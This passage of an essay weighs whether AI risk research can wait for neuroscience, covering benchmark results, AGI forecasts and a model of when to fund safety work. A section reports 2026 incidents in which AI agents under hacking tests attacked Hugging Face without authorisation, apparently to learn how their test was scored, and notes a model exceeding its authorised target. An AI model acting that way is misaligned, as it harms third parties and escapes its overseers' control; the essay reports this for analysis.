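Here *r* is the reward the program has just received and *γ* is a number, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less. If *δ* is positive, things are going better than expected, and the program raises its estimate for the last situation by a small fraction of *δ*. Zador and colleagues describe a direct line of inspiration from animal behaviour and neural activity to reinforcement learning. They cite a famous 1997 study, which found that dopamine neurons signal something very like *δ*, but Richard Sutton had already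 published the algorithm in 1988.

Sutton studied psychology, and he and Andrew Barto wanted to explain how animals learn to expect food when they hear a bell. Gershman compares their 1981 and 1990 papers on the subject, which drew on largely the same experiments. He argues that if the experiments had strongly inspired them, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm by 1981. They found it only after years of working out what problem a learner has to solve. This test is rather strict, since the experiments may have kept them interested in the right problem during those years. Gershman accepts that animal learning inspired the algorithm in a weak sense.

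The most important case for today's AI is attention, the transformer's central mechanism. When the network produces a word, attention weights every word in the input by its relevance. Zador and colleagues say that attention in the brain loosely inspired such networks, and they cite a 1998 neuroscience model of what draws visual attention. The neuroscience writer Keith Murray disagrees. According to his essay *The promise of NeuroAI* (2024), computer scientists rediscovered the idea in 2014 because their translation programs had to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, which was too short for long sentences. He says they took nothing from the 1998 model. Murray may separate the neuroscience from the AI work too sharply, since Hinton co-wrote a 2010 paper on a network that took in pictures by glimpses, much as an eye does.

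The next step went against the brain's example. Earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning that they processed words one at a time and fed their activity back into themselves. Brains are full of such loops. The transformer of 2017 dropped recurrence, processed the whole sentence at once and performed better. Murray suggests that engineers had stuck with recurrence partly because the brain uses it.

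### The case for NeuroAI, and a filter for the Moon

AI has drawn on neuroscience in the past, but that does not show it will need to do so again. Zador and colleagues argue that it will, and they want large public investment in NeuroAI, research that uses findings about brains to build or understand AI and uses AI models to understand brains. In 2022 a computer could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built a machine that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and lay out the pieces. Zador and colleagues think abstract reasoning is a recent addition to much older skills of perception and movement. They therefore propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver might have to build a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They expect that once AI matches animals, the remaining step to human intelligence will be considerably smaller.

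They also answer the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. Pioneers of flight did study birds, and modern engineers can ignore birds only because they aren't trying to match what birds do. Anyone who wanted a machine to fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch would be wise to watch how a bird does it. This is a good reason to expect that neuroscience would help engineers build a humanlike machine. But the lack of such a machine is a poor reason to feel safe, because AI could be dangerous without being humanlike, just as a bomber can destroy a city without being able to land on a branch.

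The evidence supports Zador and colleagues on energy. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for more than 5,000 years. This shows that AI is expensive, but companies have been willing to pay for it.

Gershman, of Harvard and the MIT centre that Poggio founded, doubts that anyone can derive the principles of intelligence directly from brain recordings. Researchers have to know what kind of pattern to look for, and they have learned this largely from other fields, such as information theory and statistics. He proposes that they look for convergence instead. If engineers invent an algorithm and neuroscientists later find evidence of it in the brain, the engineers are probably on the right track, at least if they want humanlike intelligence. Attention might be an example. *Brain-AI convergence* (2026) lists attention-like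 processing among the features that transformers share with the cortex, but according to The Transmitter, neurons probably could not easily do the multiplication involved.

Murray supports Gershman with the history of the Kalman filter, a method for working out where something is from a series of unreliable measurements. An invented example shows how it works. A spacecraft's computer predicts that the craft is 1,000 kilometres from the Moon, with an uncertainty (strictly, a variance) of 4. A sensor then gives 1,006 kilometres, with an uncertainty of 2. The filter moves the prediction towards the measurement by a fraction *K*:

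*K* = 4 / (4 + 2) = 2/3

new estimate = 1,000 + 2/3 × (1,006 − 1,000) = 1,004 kilometres

The uncertainty falls to 4 × (1 − 2/3), or about 1.3, lower than the uncertainty of either the prediction or the sensor. The computer can now discard the measurement, because the next step needs only the latest estimate and its uncertainty.

The electrical engineer Rudolf Kálmán published his filter in 1960, when a team at NASA's Ames Research Center was trying to design a system to track a spacecraft on its way around the Moon. The best method the team had, the Wiener filter, needed measurements in regular batches, so the crew would have had to keep supplying them. Kálmán's filter could handle irregular measurements. The team spent a winter extending it and by early 1961 had good evidence from simulations that it worked. In 1995 cognitive scientists at MIT found that the filter predicted how people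 behave when they move an arm to a target in the dark. In 2007 theorists proposed a circuit of neurons that could implement the filter. Murray adds that nobody has yet found conclusive evidence of such a circuit in the brain.

Murray chose an example that suits his argument, and the artificial neuron is an equally clear example of an idea that passed from the study of brains to engineering. But Gershman and Murray can accept that brains sometimes give engineers good ideas, while anyone who wants risk research to wait for neuroscience has to show that engineers cannot build capable AI without more of these ideas.

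Several people with a deep interest in the brain no longer think capable AI depends on understanding it. Hinton said on the 2023 panel that for 50 years he had expected AI to work a bit better if people made it a bit more like the brain, but "I no longer really believe that". Demis Hassabis, who has a doctorate in neuroscience and runs Google DeepMind, thought the brain could still inspire AI research but that its influence had perhaps peaked. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, because it gave AI researchers an enormous, ready supply of human knowledge. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, thought there might be one, two or three big ideas left to borrow from the brain. Hassabis and Sutskever had a commercial interest in the methods they praised, but Hinton had left Google earlier that year.

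### Finding the algorithm without explaining the brain

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies neuroscience, argues that even if engineers do need those last few ideas from the brain, they could get them without understanding the brain in the sense that most neuroscientists intend. His *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020) uses the example of the roughly thirty neurons that control a lobster's stomach. Researchers have mapped all the connections and studied the circuit for decades, but they still cannot fully explain how it works. Yet the circuit simply produces a rhythm, and a programmer can do that in a single line of code.

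Byrnes expects many brain circuits to be like this, because evolution uses whatever happens to work. In 1996 Adrian Thompson had a computer evolve a circuit of 37 logic gates by trial and error. The circuit did its job, but it behaved differently on chips that were supposed to be identical, apparently because it relied on electrical quirks that no engineer would have used. Neurons have far more quirks than logic gates. But Byrnes thinks that if a brain circuit is useful, people can find out what it does and why that helps, and then write ordinary code that does the same.

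The distinction matters most for learning. A learning algorithm is a procedure for changing connections in response to experience. A trained brain is the result after, say, forty years, when billions of connections hold a person's grammar, friends' faces and route to work. To explain that brain, a scientist would have to work out what all those connections do. To build something with similar abilities, an engineer might need only the procedure, a large enough network and plenty of experience. Language models show that people can build a capable system without understanding it in depth. Their makers wrote the training procedure and can look up every connection in the finished network, yet, as The Transmitter notes, this has not given them a deep understanding of how it works.

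A neuroscientist who says understanding the brain will take centuries and an engineer who expects a brain-inspired machine much sooner could both be right. Byrnes even thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons. People know which human abilities they want to explain, whereas any detail of the worm might be an accident or an adaptation to something that happens once in five generations.

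Byrnes calls his optimism a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling". It depends on the cortex using much the same algorithm throughout, which neuroscientists dispute. He is much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks supply inborn drives. One reader objected that a brain-like machine would need special hardware to be affordable. Byrnes replied that a computer could use about 10,000 times as much energy as a brain before its electricity cost as much as a worker on the local minimum wage.

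If Byrnes is even roughly right, needing a few ideas from the brain would delay engineers much less than needing a full explanation of it.

### What the 2026 scores measure

Another way to test the condition is to see whether engineers have got stuck. Bouchard's *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (November 2025) lists six problems researchers must solve before they can build AGI, and claims that large language models have made no progress on any of them. Two tests have since produced striking results, though both results need careful interpretation.

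ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts an AI system into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score depends on both success and the number of moves. If a person needs 10 moves for a level and the AI needs 100, the AI scores (10/100)², or 1%. It gets no bonus for using fewer moves than the person.

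| Date (2026) | System | ARC-AGI-3 score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | Official test at launch |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Standard set-up |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | Standard set-up |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard set-up |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Set-up with OpenAI's own memory features |

Astra, OpenAI's newest released model, has two ARC-AGI-3 results from the same day: 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard set-up the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from move to move and compresses long histories. Many people, including journalists at The Next Web, compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web later corrected its comparison in *OpenAI’s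 AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for a few months. François Chollet, who created the tests, considers memory features fair if a company did not develop them for the test and offers them to all its customers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems. In late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems (13%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. The models in that comparison could search the web and run code. Epoch AI issued a corrected set of 43 problems in June 2026, and in September OpenAI reported a score of 98% for Astra. OpenAI funded the test and had access to 28 of the original problems with their solutions. This access can hardly be the whole explanation for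 the models' scores, since two runs of GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems in total, five of them from the 20 that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI.

### Bouchard's six problems a year later

Hierarchical planning means breaking a task into smaller tasks, which are themselves broken into smaller ones. In Bouchard's example, making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen, which may include stepping over the cat. Astra did something like this in ARC-AGI-3. It wrote ordered sequences of moves in its notes, and when ARC Prize gave it a place to run its own code, it wrote a maze solver for one game and then added programs for combat and for moving patrols. AI systems can also complete increasingly long tasks, which suggests progress. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they are much easier to plan for than a real kitchen, where the cat may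 move unexpectedly.

There is less to report on continual learning, at least as Bouchard defines it. People never stop learning, whereas a company normally trains a model and then releases it with its connections fixed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and summarise old material. This is learning of a kind, since the model could use what it had found out many moves earlier. But its connections stayed the same, and a new copy of the model would have to find everything out again.

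Neither test bears on learning from video. A language model can list the likeliest next words and give each a probability, but the pixels in the next moment of a video could be arranged in far too many ways to list. Bouchard accepts one possible sign of progress, V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 when LeCun was its chief AI scientist. It predicts an abstract description of the missing parts of a video instead of their pixels. After training on more than a million hours of internet video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan how a robot arm should pick up and put down objects in labs that were not in its training data. These are Meta's own results, as Bouchard points out, and the tasks were much simpler than building a dam.

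Data efficiency is the ability to learn from few examples. Bouchard contrasts people with AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that studied 971,000 human games of *StarCraft II*, roughly 18 years of continuous play, and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Astra, by contrast, used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the ARC-AGI-3 levels when it ran with OpenAI's memory features, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize counted moves only from the start of each game, so the figures exclude the data Astra was trained on. Hinton would reply that people bring an education to the test too. He said in 2023 that critics used to compare an MIT student with an untrained network, and that the gap is much smaller when the comparison is with a large language model. He seems to be right about new tasks. But a child learns from far fewer words than a language model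 does, and neither test shows that a machine could learn from so few.

People disagree most about generalisation, or coping with things unlike the training data. Bouchard cites a test in which image models recognised objects 99.6% of the time in ordinary poses but 67.1% in unusual ones, such as an upside-down folding chair. People did equally well with both. ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath set problems that the models should not have seen, so high scores on them look like strong evidence of progress. But Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When one game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar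 puzzles, though he can't tell what Anthropic did. OpenAI released Astra even later, so the same doubt applies to its score.

Even so, Bouchard's claim of no progress is hard to defend. Before any of these results, a reader objected that OpenAI's o3 model had matched people on an earlier ARC test. Bouchard answered that AI systems may have had a "mustard seed" of generalisation since at least 2016, when some of AlphaGo's moves struck Go players as creative. The reader replied that GPT-3 could not have solved the ARC puzzles even with a trillion attempts, so something must have improved. Bouchard's better argument is that tests designed for people may not measure the same thing in machines. Several language models score above 100 on IQ tests, and nobody concludes from this that they have general intelligence.

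The high scores may be most misleading about reliability. Bouchard notes that some jobs need a machine to be right 99.999% of the time, and a score of 99.9% in games with fixed rules is weak evidence of that reliability. Astra's results in the standard set-up were also erratic. It scored 35.2% with its reasoning switched off but 17.5% with a little reasoning, which seems to have made it worse. However, OpenAI reports a large improvement in its own test of whether its models stay within their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible. It says that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

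### A new approach need not come from the brain

Some distinguished researchers still think language models will not get much further. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted LeCun as calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. ARC Prize is more impressed, but it does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it notes that the ARC games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. On the 2023 panel, Pietro Perona of Caltech said that machines could not understand causes until they carried out experiments, and that no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at designing an experiment. Astra now does very simple experiments to work out the rules of a game, but a biologist also has to decide what is worth finding out.

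Even if LeCun is right that AI needs a new approach, it doesn't have to come from neuroscience. He signed the case for NeuroAI and often compares machines with animals and children, but V-JEPA 2 is a neural network that engineers trained on video without first having to discover how an animal's brain predicts what it will see. Bouchard likewise describes the six obstacles as problems in fundamental AI research. An engineer might solve continual learning by copying the brain's memory system, or with a method that no brain uses.

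Hassabis said in 2023 that five years earlier he would have been discussing how machines could ever form abstract concepts, and whether they would need a body or a simulated world to do it. Language models then learned a good deal about such concepts from text. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he said. Anyone who expects the remaining obstacles to last until neuroscientists solve them needs a reason to think they are different from this one.

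## How much time there is and which research can wait

If engineers can build dangerous AI without a science of the mind, research on long-term AI risk can safely wait only if such AI is far away. Recent forecasts of AGI range from 2028 to around 2050, partly because forecasters define it differently. People who agree on the date can still disagree about waiting, because researchers who start later will know more about the AI they are trying to make safe.

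### What the forecasters are forecasting

The AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts a series of milestones, starting with the Automated Coder. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how AI companies could pace their work, describes the Automated Coder as an AI that can do all the work of software engineers. Since AI researchers spend much of their time writing software, such a system would speed up work on its successors. In 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches this milestone in 2027. By January 2026 the group had moved the date to the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034, according to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*, a Croatian news report.

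Two other forecasts pool many people's opinions. The website Metaculus takes predictions from anyone. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. It published its spring 2026 results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI": one system passes a Turing test, a test of common sense and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
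| AI Futures, January 2026 | An AI fully automates software engineering | Early 2030s |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system": one system passes a two-hour Turing test and hard tests of knowledge and programming, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | An AI does better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
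| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Bouchard, November 2025 | An AI learns new skills quickly and from little data, as people do | Well under 0.1% by the end of 2032 |

The institute's experts give an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree AGI exists. Half of that probability falls before their median year, 2050, so they give AGI roughly a 40% chance by then. The institute also reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

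Bouchard points out that experts and superforecasters expect AGI after 2045, which makes a very low probability of AGI by 2032 seem less unusual. But a late median forecast still allows a fair chance of early arrival. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 might well give it a 5% chance by 2032, which is fifty times Bouchard's upper limit. Bouchard therefore needs separate reasons for being so confident that AGI won't arrive by 2032.

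Bouchard's main reason is that AI learns too slowly. AlphaStar had 60,000 years of practice at *StarCraft II*, more than 2,500 times as much as a professional player, even if we generously assume that the player has spent 23 years playing. Bouchard doubts that companies can make up the difference with more computing power, and cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord calculated that companies would need a million new data centres and five times the electricity the world generates in a year to scale up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as they already have.

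That is a strong argument against reaching AGI by doing more of the same. It is weaker if engineers find more efficient ways to train models, and Bouchard admits that AI has come to need less data over the past decade, though not nearly fast enough to close the gap. Bouchard also wrote that no language model had produced a correct new idea in any academic field. Mitchell reports that AI systems have since helped people solve long-standing problems in mathematics. A forecast of under 1 in 1,000 leaves very little room for such surprises.

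### The length of tasks AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, has produced the best-known measurements of the trend. Its researchers time people on software tasks, then see which tasks an AI can complete. They fit a curve to the results and report the system's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. If *t* is how long the task takes a person and *h* is the time horizon, the curve can be written:

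chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

The number *b* describes how quickly the AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that *b* is 1 and the horizon is 12 hours. The AI then completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours and 80% of those that take 3 hours, but it reaches 99% only on tasks that take about seven minutes.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figures that made the measure famous. The model behind the first ChatGPT had a horizon of about 30 seconds. GPT-4 reached 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025. In February 2026, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

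The length of tasks AI can complete is clearly growing exponentially, but the rate depends on the tasks and the period. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI could complete tasks of about 30 minutes 80% of the time, and that this length had been doubling every seven months. METR (2026) also estimates the 50% horizon, the length of task AI completes half the time. When it updated its set of tasks in January, the doubling time for that horizon since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The new tasks raised the estimated horizon for GPT-5 by 55% and cut it for one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed.

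METR has repeatedly warned people not to read too much into the latest numbers. Lee quotes METR's David Rein insisting that his colleagues are serious when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, which covers about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. The estimate is so uncertain because METR needs some tasks that a model fails, and it was running out of them. In May METR added that values above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

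Measuring AI progress by task length can also mislead, because difficulty doesn't rise evenly with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. So going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This makes the progress between GPT-4 and o1 look less impressive, because most of it fell within the range where difficulty barely rises. The later rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours was outside that range, so the finding gives no reason to discount it.

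The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and that a graph of software tasks doesn't show whether an AI can watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. Both points are fair, but for some dangers a 50% success rate is enough. An AI that breaks into half the networks it attacks is already a serious problem, even though someone hiring an accountant would need more reliability than that.

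METR has since tried to test a wider range of work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents results with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

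In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and finds that AI manages much shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply. He also says the gap is growing, because the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Four months is a short period for judging a trend, but the figures come from real projects, and anyone who uses METR's graph to predict when AGI will arrive has to explain the difference.

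Evidence from inside Anthropic points the other way. METR spent 11 weeks there in 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and made a very uncertain estimate that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. In informal polls, staff guessed that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

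Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes a post by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, who wrote that publishing the evidence could show other developers how to go faster. METR also noted that its measure uses tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

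The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. A year earlier, many people were moving their forecasts later because AI's abilities had turned out to be so uneven, according to Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report and is quoted by tportal. When forecasts move this much in a year, it is unwise to plan around any one of them.

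### What AI agents did without authorisation in 2026

Knowing when AGI will arrive would not settle how much time there is, because AI could get out of control before it matches people at everything. Until recently, most of the evidence for this came from thought experiments and staged tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026 carried out by AI agents, which are AI systems that do tasks with little supervision. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's incident report, published in August, the company worked out on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were the likely attackers.

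These incidents show that AI agents can enter systems without authorisation and that the people responsible may not notice for days, so loss of control in this limited sense is no longer speculative. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. If so, their behaviour was a much more harmful version of what the program did when it drove in circles to collect points.

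These incidents fell far short of a catastrophe. People found out what had happened and moved to contain the agents. The incidents don't show that any AI system has a lasting wish for power or could resist a determined effort to switch it off, and nobody can derive a probability of human extinction from them. Some happened during hacking tests in which developers had asked for an attack and failed to confine it, so they are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

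They do weaken one argument for waiting. None of these agents was an AGI by Bouchard's definition, because none learned as quickly and flexibly as a person. So even if Bouchard is right about AGI, researchers would still have a control problem to study in 2026.

### How fast brain research and AI are moving

Brain research might still produce a theory of intelligence first if it were moving fast enough. The best comparison of speeds is in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how neuroscience could help make AI safe. The survey uses published recordings made since 1990 to estimate how quickly the number of neurons that scientists can record at once has been growing. Some scientists record with electrodes, which pick up the electrical pulses of nearby neurons, and others with imaging, in which a microscope films neurons that glow when active.

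Bouchard's forecast covers about seven years. A quantity that doubles every *d* years grows by a factor of 2<sup>7/*d*</sup> in that time.

| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, electrodes | 5.2 years | About 2.5-fold |
| Neurons recorded at once, imaging | 1.6 years | About 21-fold |
| Computing power for AI | 6 to 10 months | About 340-fold to 16,000-fold |

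Newer figures do not narrow the gap. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, from October 2026, says the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is the fast end of the range. Growth in electrode recording has sped up a little. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording estimated a doubling time of 7.4 years in 2011, Stevenson later revised this to about 6 years, and the 5.2-year figure continues that trend.

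The imaging figure is less encouraging than it looks. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) explains that scientists who film more neurons usually give up something else, such as speed, depth or a clear signal. *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) likewise notes that "recording from *N* neurons" has come to mean different things in different experiments. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* therefore multiplies the number of neurons by how many times per second the equipment can usefully measure each one, counting at most 200 measurements per second. By this measure, filming a million neurons twice a second equals recording 10,000 neurons 200 times a second.

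The largest recordings in mice have reached about a million neurons. Even at the imaging rate, reaching the 100 billion in a human brain would take between 16 and 17 doublings, or about 27 years, and that assumes microscopes will become able to image neurons deep inside a human head. Mineault and colleagues conclude that recording every neuron will not become feasible in time to matter for AI safety. They add that a concerted investment in the technology could make recording capacity grow faster than it has so far, particularly for electrodes.

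But none of these rates measures understanding. People can list every connection in the lobster's stomach circuit, or in a language model, and still can't fully explain either. In the models of brain activity that Mineault and colleagues describe, predictions improve only linearly as the amount of data grows exponentially. And a model can predict what neurons will do without anyone knowing why they do it.

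Understanding could also come sooner than progress in recording neurons suggests, because neurons often act together and scientists may not need to record all of them. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, Mineault and colleagues found only about 30 independent patterns of activity that they could measure reliably. A good idea might also help scientists make sense of data they already have.

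The figure for computing power is also an imperfect measure of progress, because it counts what companies put into AI, and a thousandfold increase doesn't make a system a thousand times as capable. The comparison therefore can't show which field will finish first, but it does make it hard to argue that brain science is catching up, so research on AI risk can wait.

### The case for waiting

Bouchard argues for delay because researchers will know more later. If in five, ten or fifteen years they understand how to build AGI, Bouchard suggests, a $1 million grant might then produce more useful safety knowledge than the entire fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of today's AI safety work, would produce now. In that case, a funder who spends the money today is wasting nearly all of it.

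Another reason to wait, though probably not one Bouchard would use, is that if AI can speed up research at Anthropic, it may also speed up safety research. A researcher in 2030 might then achieve in a week what now takes months. But safety work often requires the kind of judgement that AI lacked in METR's tests, where it could not design one useful evaluation. And if AI becomes good enough to do most safety research, it will probably also be good enough to speed up dangerous research, so there may be little time to use it for safety.

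To see what must be true for these arguments to hold, suppose a funder can pay for a piece of safety research now or for the same amount of work later.

- *r* is the value of work done now as a fraction of the value of later work, if AGI arrives late enough for both to be useful.
- *q* is the probability that AGI arrives before the later work can be done.
- *m* is how many times as much the early work counts if AGI does arrive early.

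Early AGI makes the later work worthless. The expected value of waiting is therefore 1 − *q*, and working now is better if:

*qmr* + (1 − *q*)*r* > 1 − *q*

If *r* = 0.2, so that work now is worth a fifth as much as later work, and *m* = 5, then working now and waiting are equally valuable when *q* is about 0.44. When *q* is 0.4, working now is worth 0.4 + 0.12 = 0.52 and waiting is worth 0.6, so the funder should wait. When *q* is 0.5, working now is worth 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and waiting 0.5, so the funder should start now.

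The multiplier *m* favours early work because if AGI comes early, people will have done less safety research by then, so each piece of it will matter more. Under the logarithmic funding curve used earlier, a field that has had a fifth of the funding gains five times as much from each extra dollar, so *m* = 5.

| Value of work now (*r*) | Multiplier (*m*) | Working now wins if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
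| 0.5 | 5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 44% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 64% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 99.95% |

The last row roughly matches Bouchard's view, if we round Moskovitz's fortune to $10 billion. Anyone who accepts that ratio should wait even if AGI is very likely to come early. But the ratio is extreme and seems to apply only to research that depends on the details of AGI. The testing, security and governance work that Coefficient Giving has funded depends much less on those details, so its *r* should be far higher.

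The value of *q* depends on how long the funder plans to wait. On Metaculus's forecast for the first general AI system, *q* is about 50% for a wait until October 2032, which favours starting now if *r* = 0.2 and *m* = 5. On the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, *q* doesn't reach about 40% until 2050. A shorter delay lowers *q*, but it also raises *r*, because researchers won't learn enough in two years to make their work five times as valuable as work done today. However, *q* should be the probability of dangerous AI, which could arrive before anything these forecasters would call AGI.

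The model is too simple because it treats early and late work as alternatives, when early work often makes later work possible. For example, a funder who waits until 2032 may find no trained researchers to fund.

### Ord on the timing of work

Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), examined this problem when AGI seemed further away. He called the main reason for delay "nearsightedness". The further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, so a researcher who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that someone else would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

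Ord also found several reasons to start early. If a field is heading in the wrong direction, people gain more by correcting it sooner. Training helps for the rest of a career, so it is best done near the beginning. Some work, such as persuading others to join the field, leads to more work later, and Ord thought an hour spent persuading people could well lead to a hundred hours of research. Finally, some research has to happen in sequence, and hiring more people at the end can't speed up a project with many stages. He was least certain about this reason, because the examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most.

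Ord concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, gaining skills and building the field, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made exceptions for research that shows whether a risk is credible or earns the subject academic respect. Ord's case for delay is more careful than Bouchard's because he specifies which work can wait. The mathematics of controlling a design nobody has built might wait, but training researchers or setting up a good testing institute takes years and will probably be useful whatever the design turns out to be.

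Ord's advice also depended on forecasts that have since changed. In the survey he used, the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among the most prominent researchers was 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for preparation is over. Researchers can now experiment on AI agents that break into real companies, so they are much less nearsighted than they were in 2014. By Ord's own reasoning, someone who believes the Metaculus date, about six years away, should already have moved on to specific research, while someone who believes the 2050 date still has almost as long as Ord thought he had.

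In a later postscript, Ord credits Owen Cotton-Barratt with another reason for early research, which is the basis for the multiplier *m*. People don't know when the danger will come, and they expect more researchers to be working on it each year. If the danger comes sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, and early research guards against that case. Ord says this effect can be large.

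His point about sequence applies to brain research at least as well as to AI risk research. To learn something about safety from the brain, scientists may have to build better recording equipment, use it on animals for years, work out what the recordings mean and then test the idea in a machine. More money might shorten some of these steps, but they can't all happen at once. If brain research can help with AI safety but will take decades to do so, that is a reason to fund it now, but not to hold back AI risk research, which would be needed most if AGI came before the brain research was finished. A 20-year brain research programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2046, after the Metaculus date but just before the superforecasters' median of 2047. One that began in 2036 would finish after both dates.

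## What brain research can contribute to AI safety

If studying brains helps people make AI safe, some of the money spent on one research programme also serves the other. The survey by Mineault and colleagues evaluates eight proposals for doing this. Some of its 15 authors were judging their own ideas. Anthony Zador, for example, wrote the section on his proposal to train AI through stages that resemble evolution. But the survey openly reports weak results, including some from the authors' own simulations.

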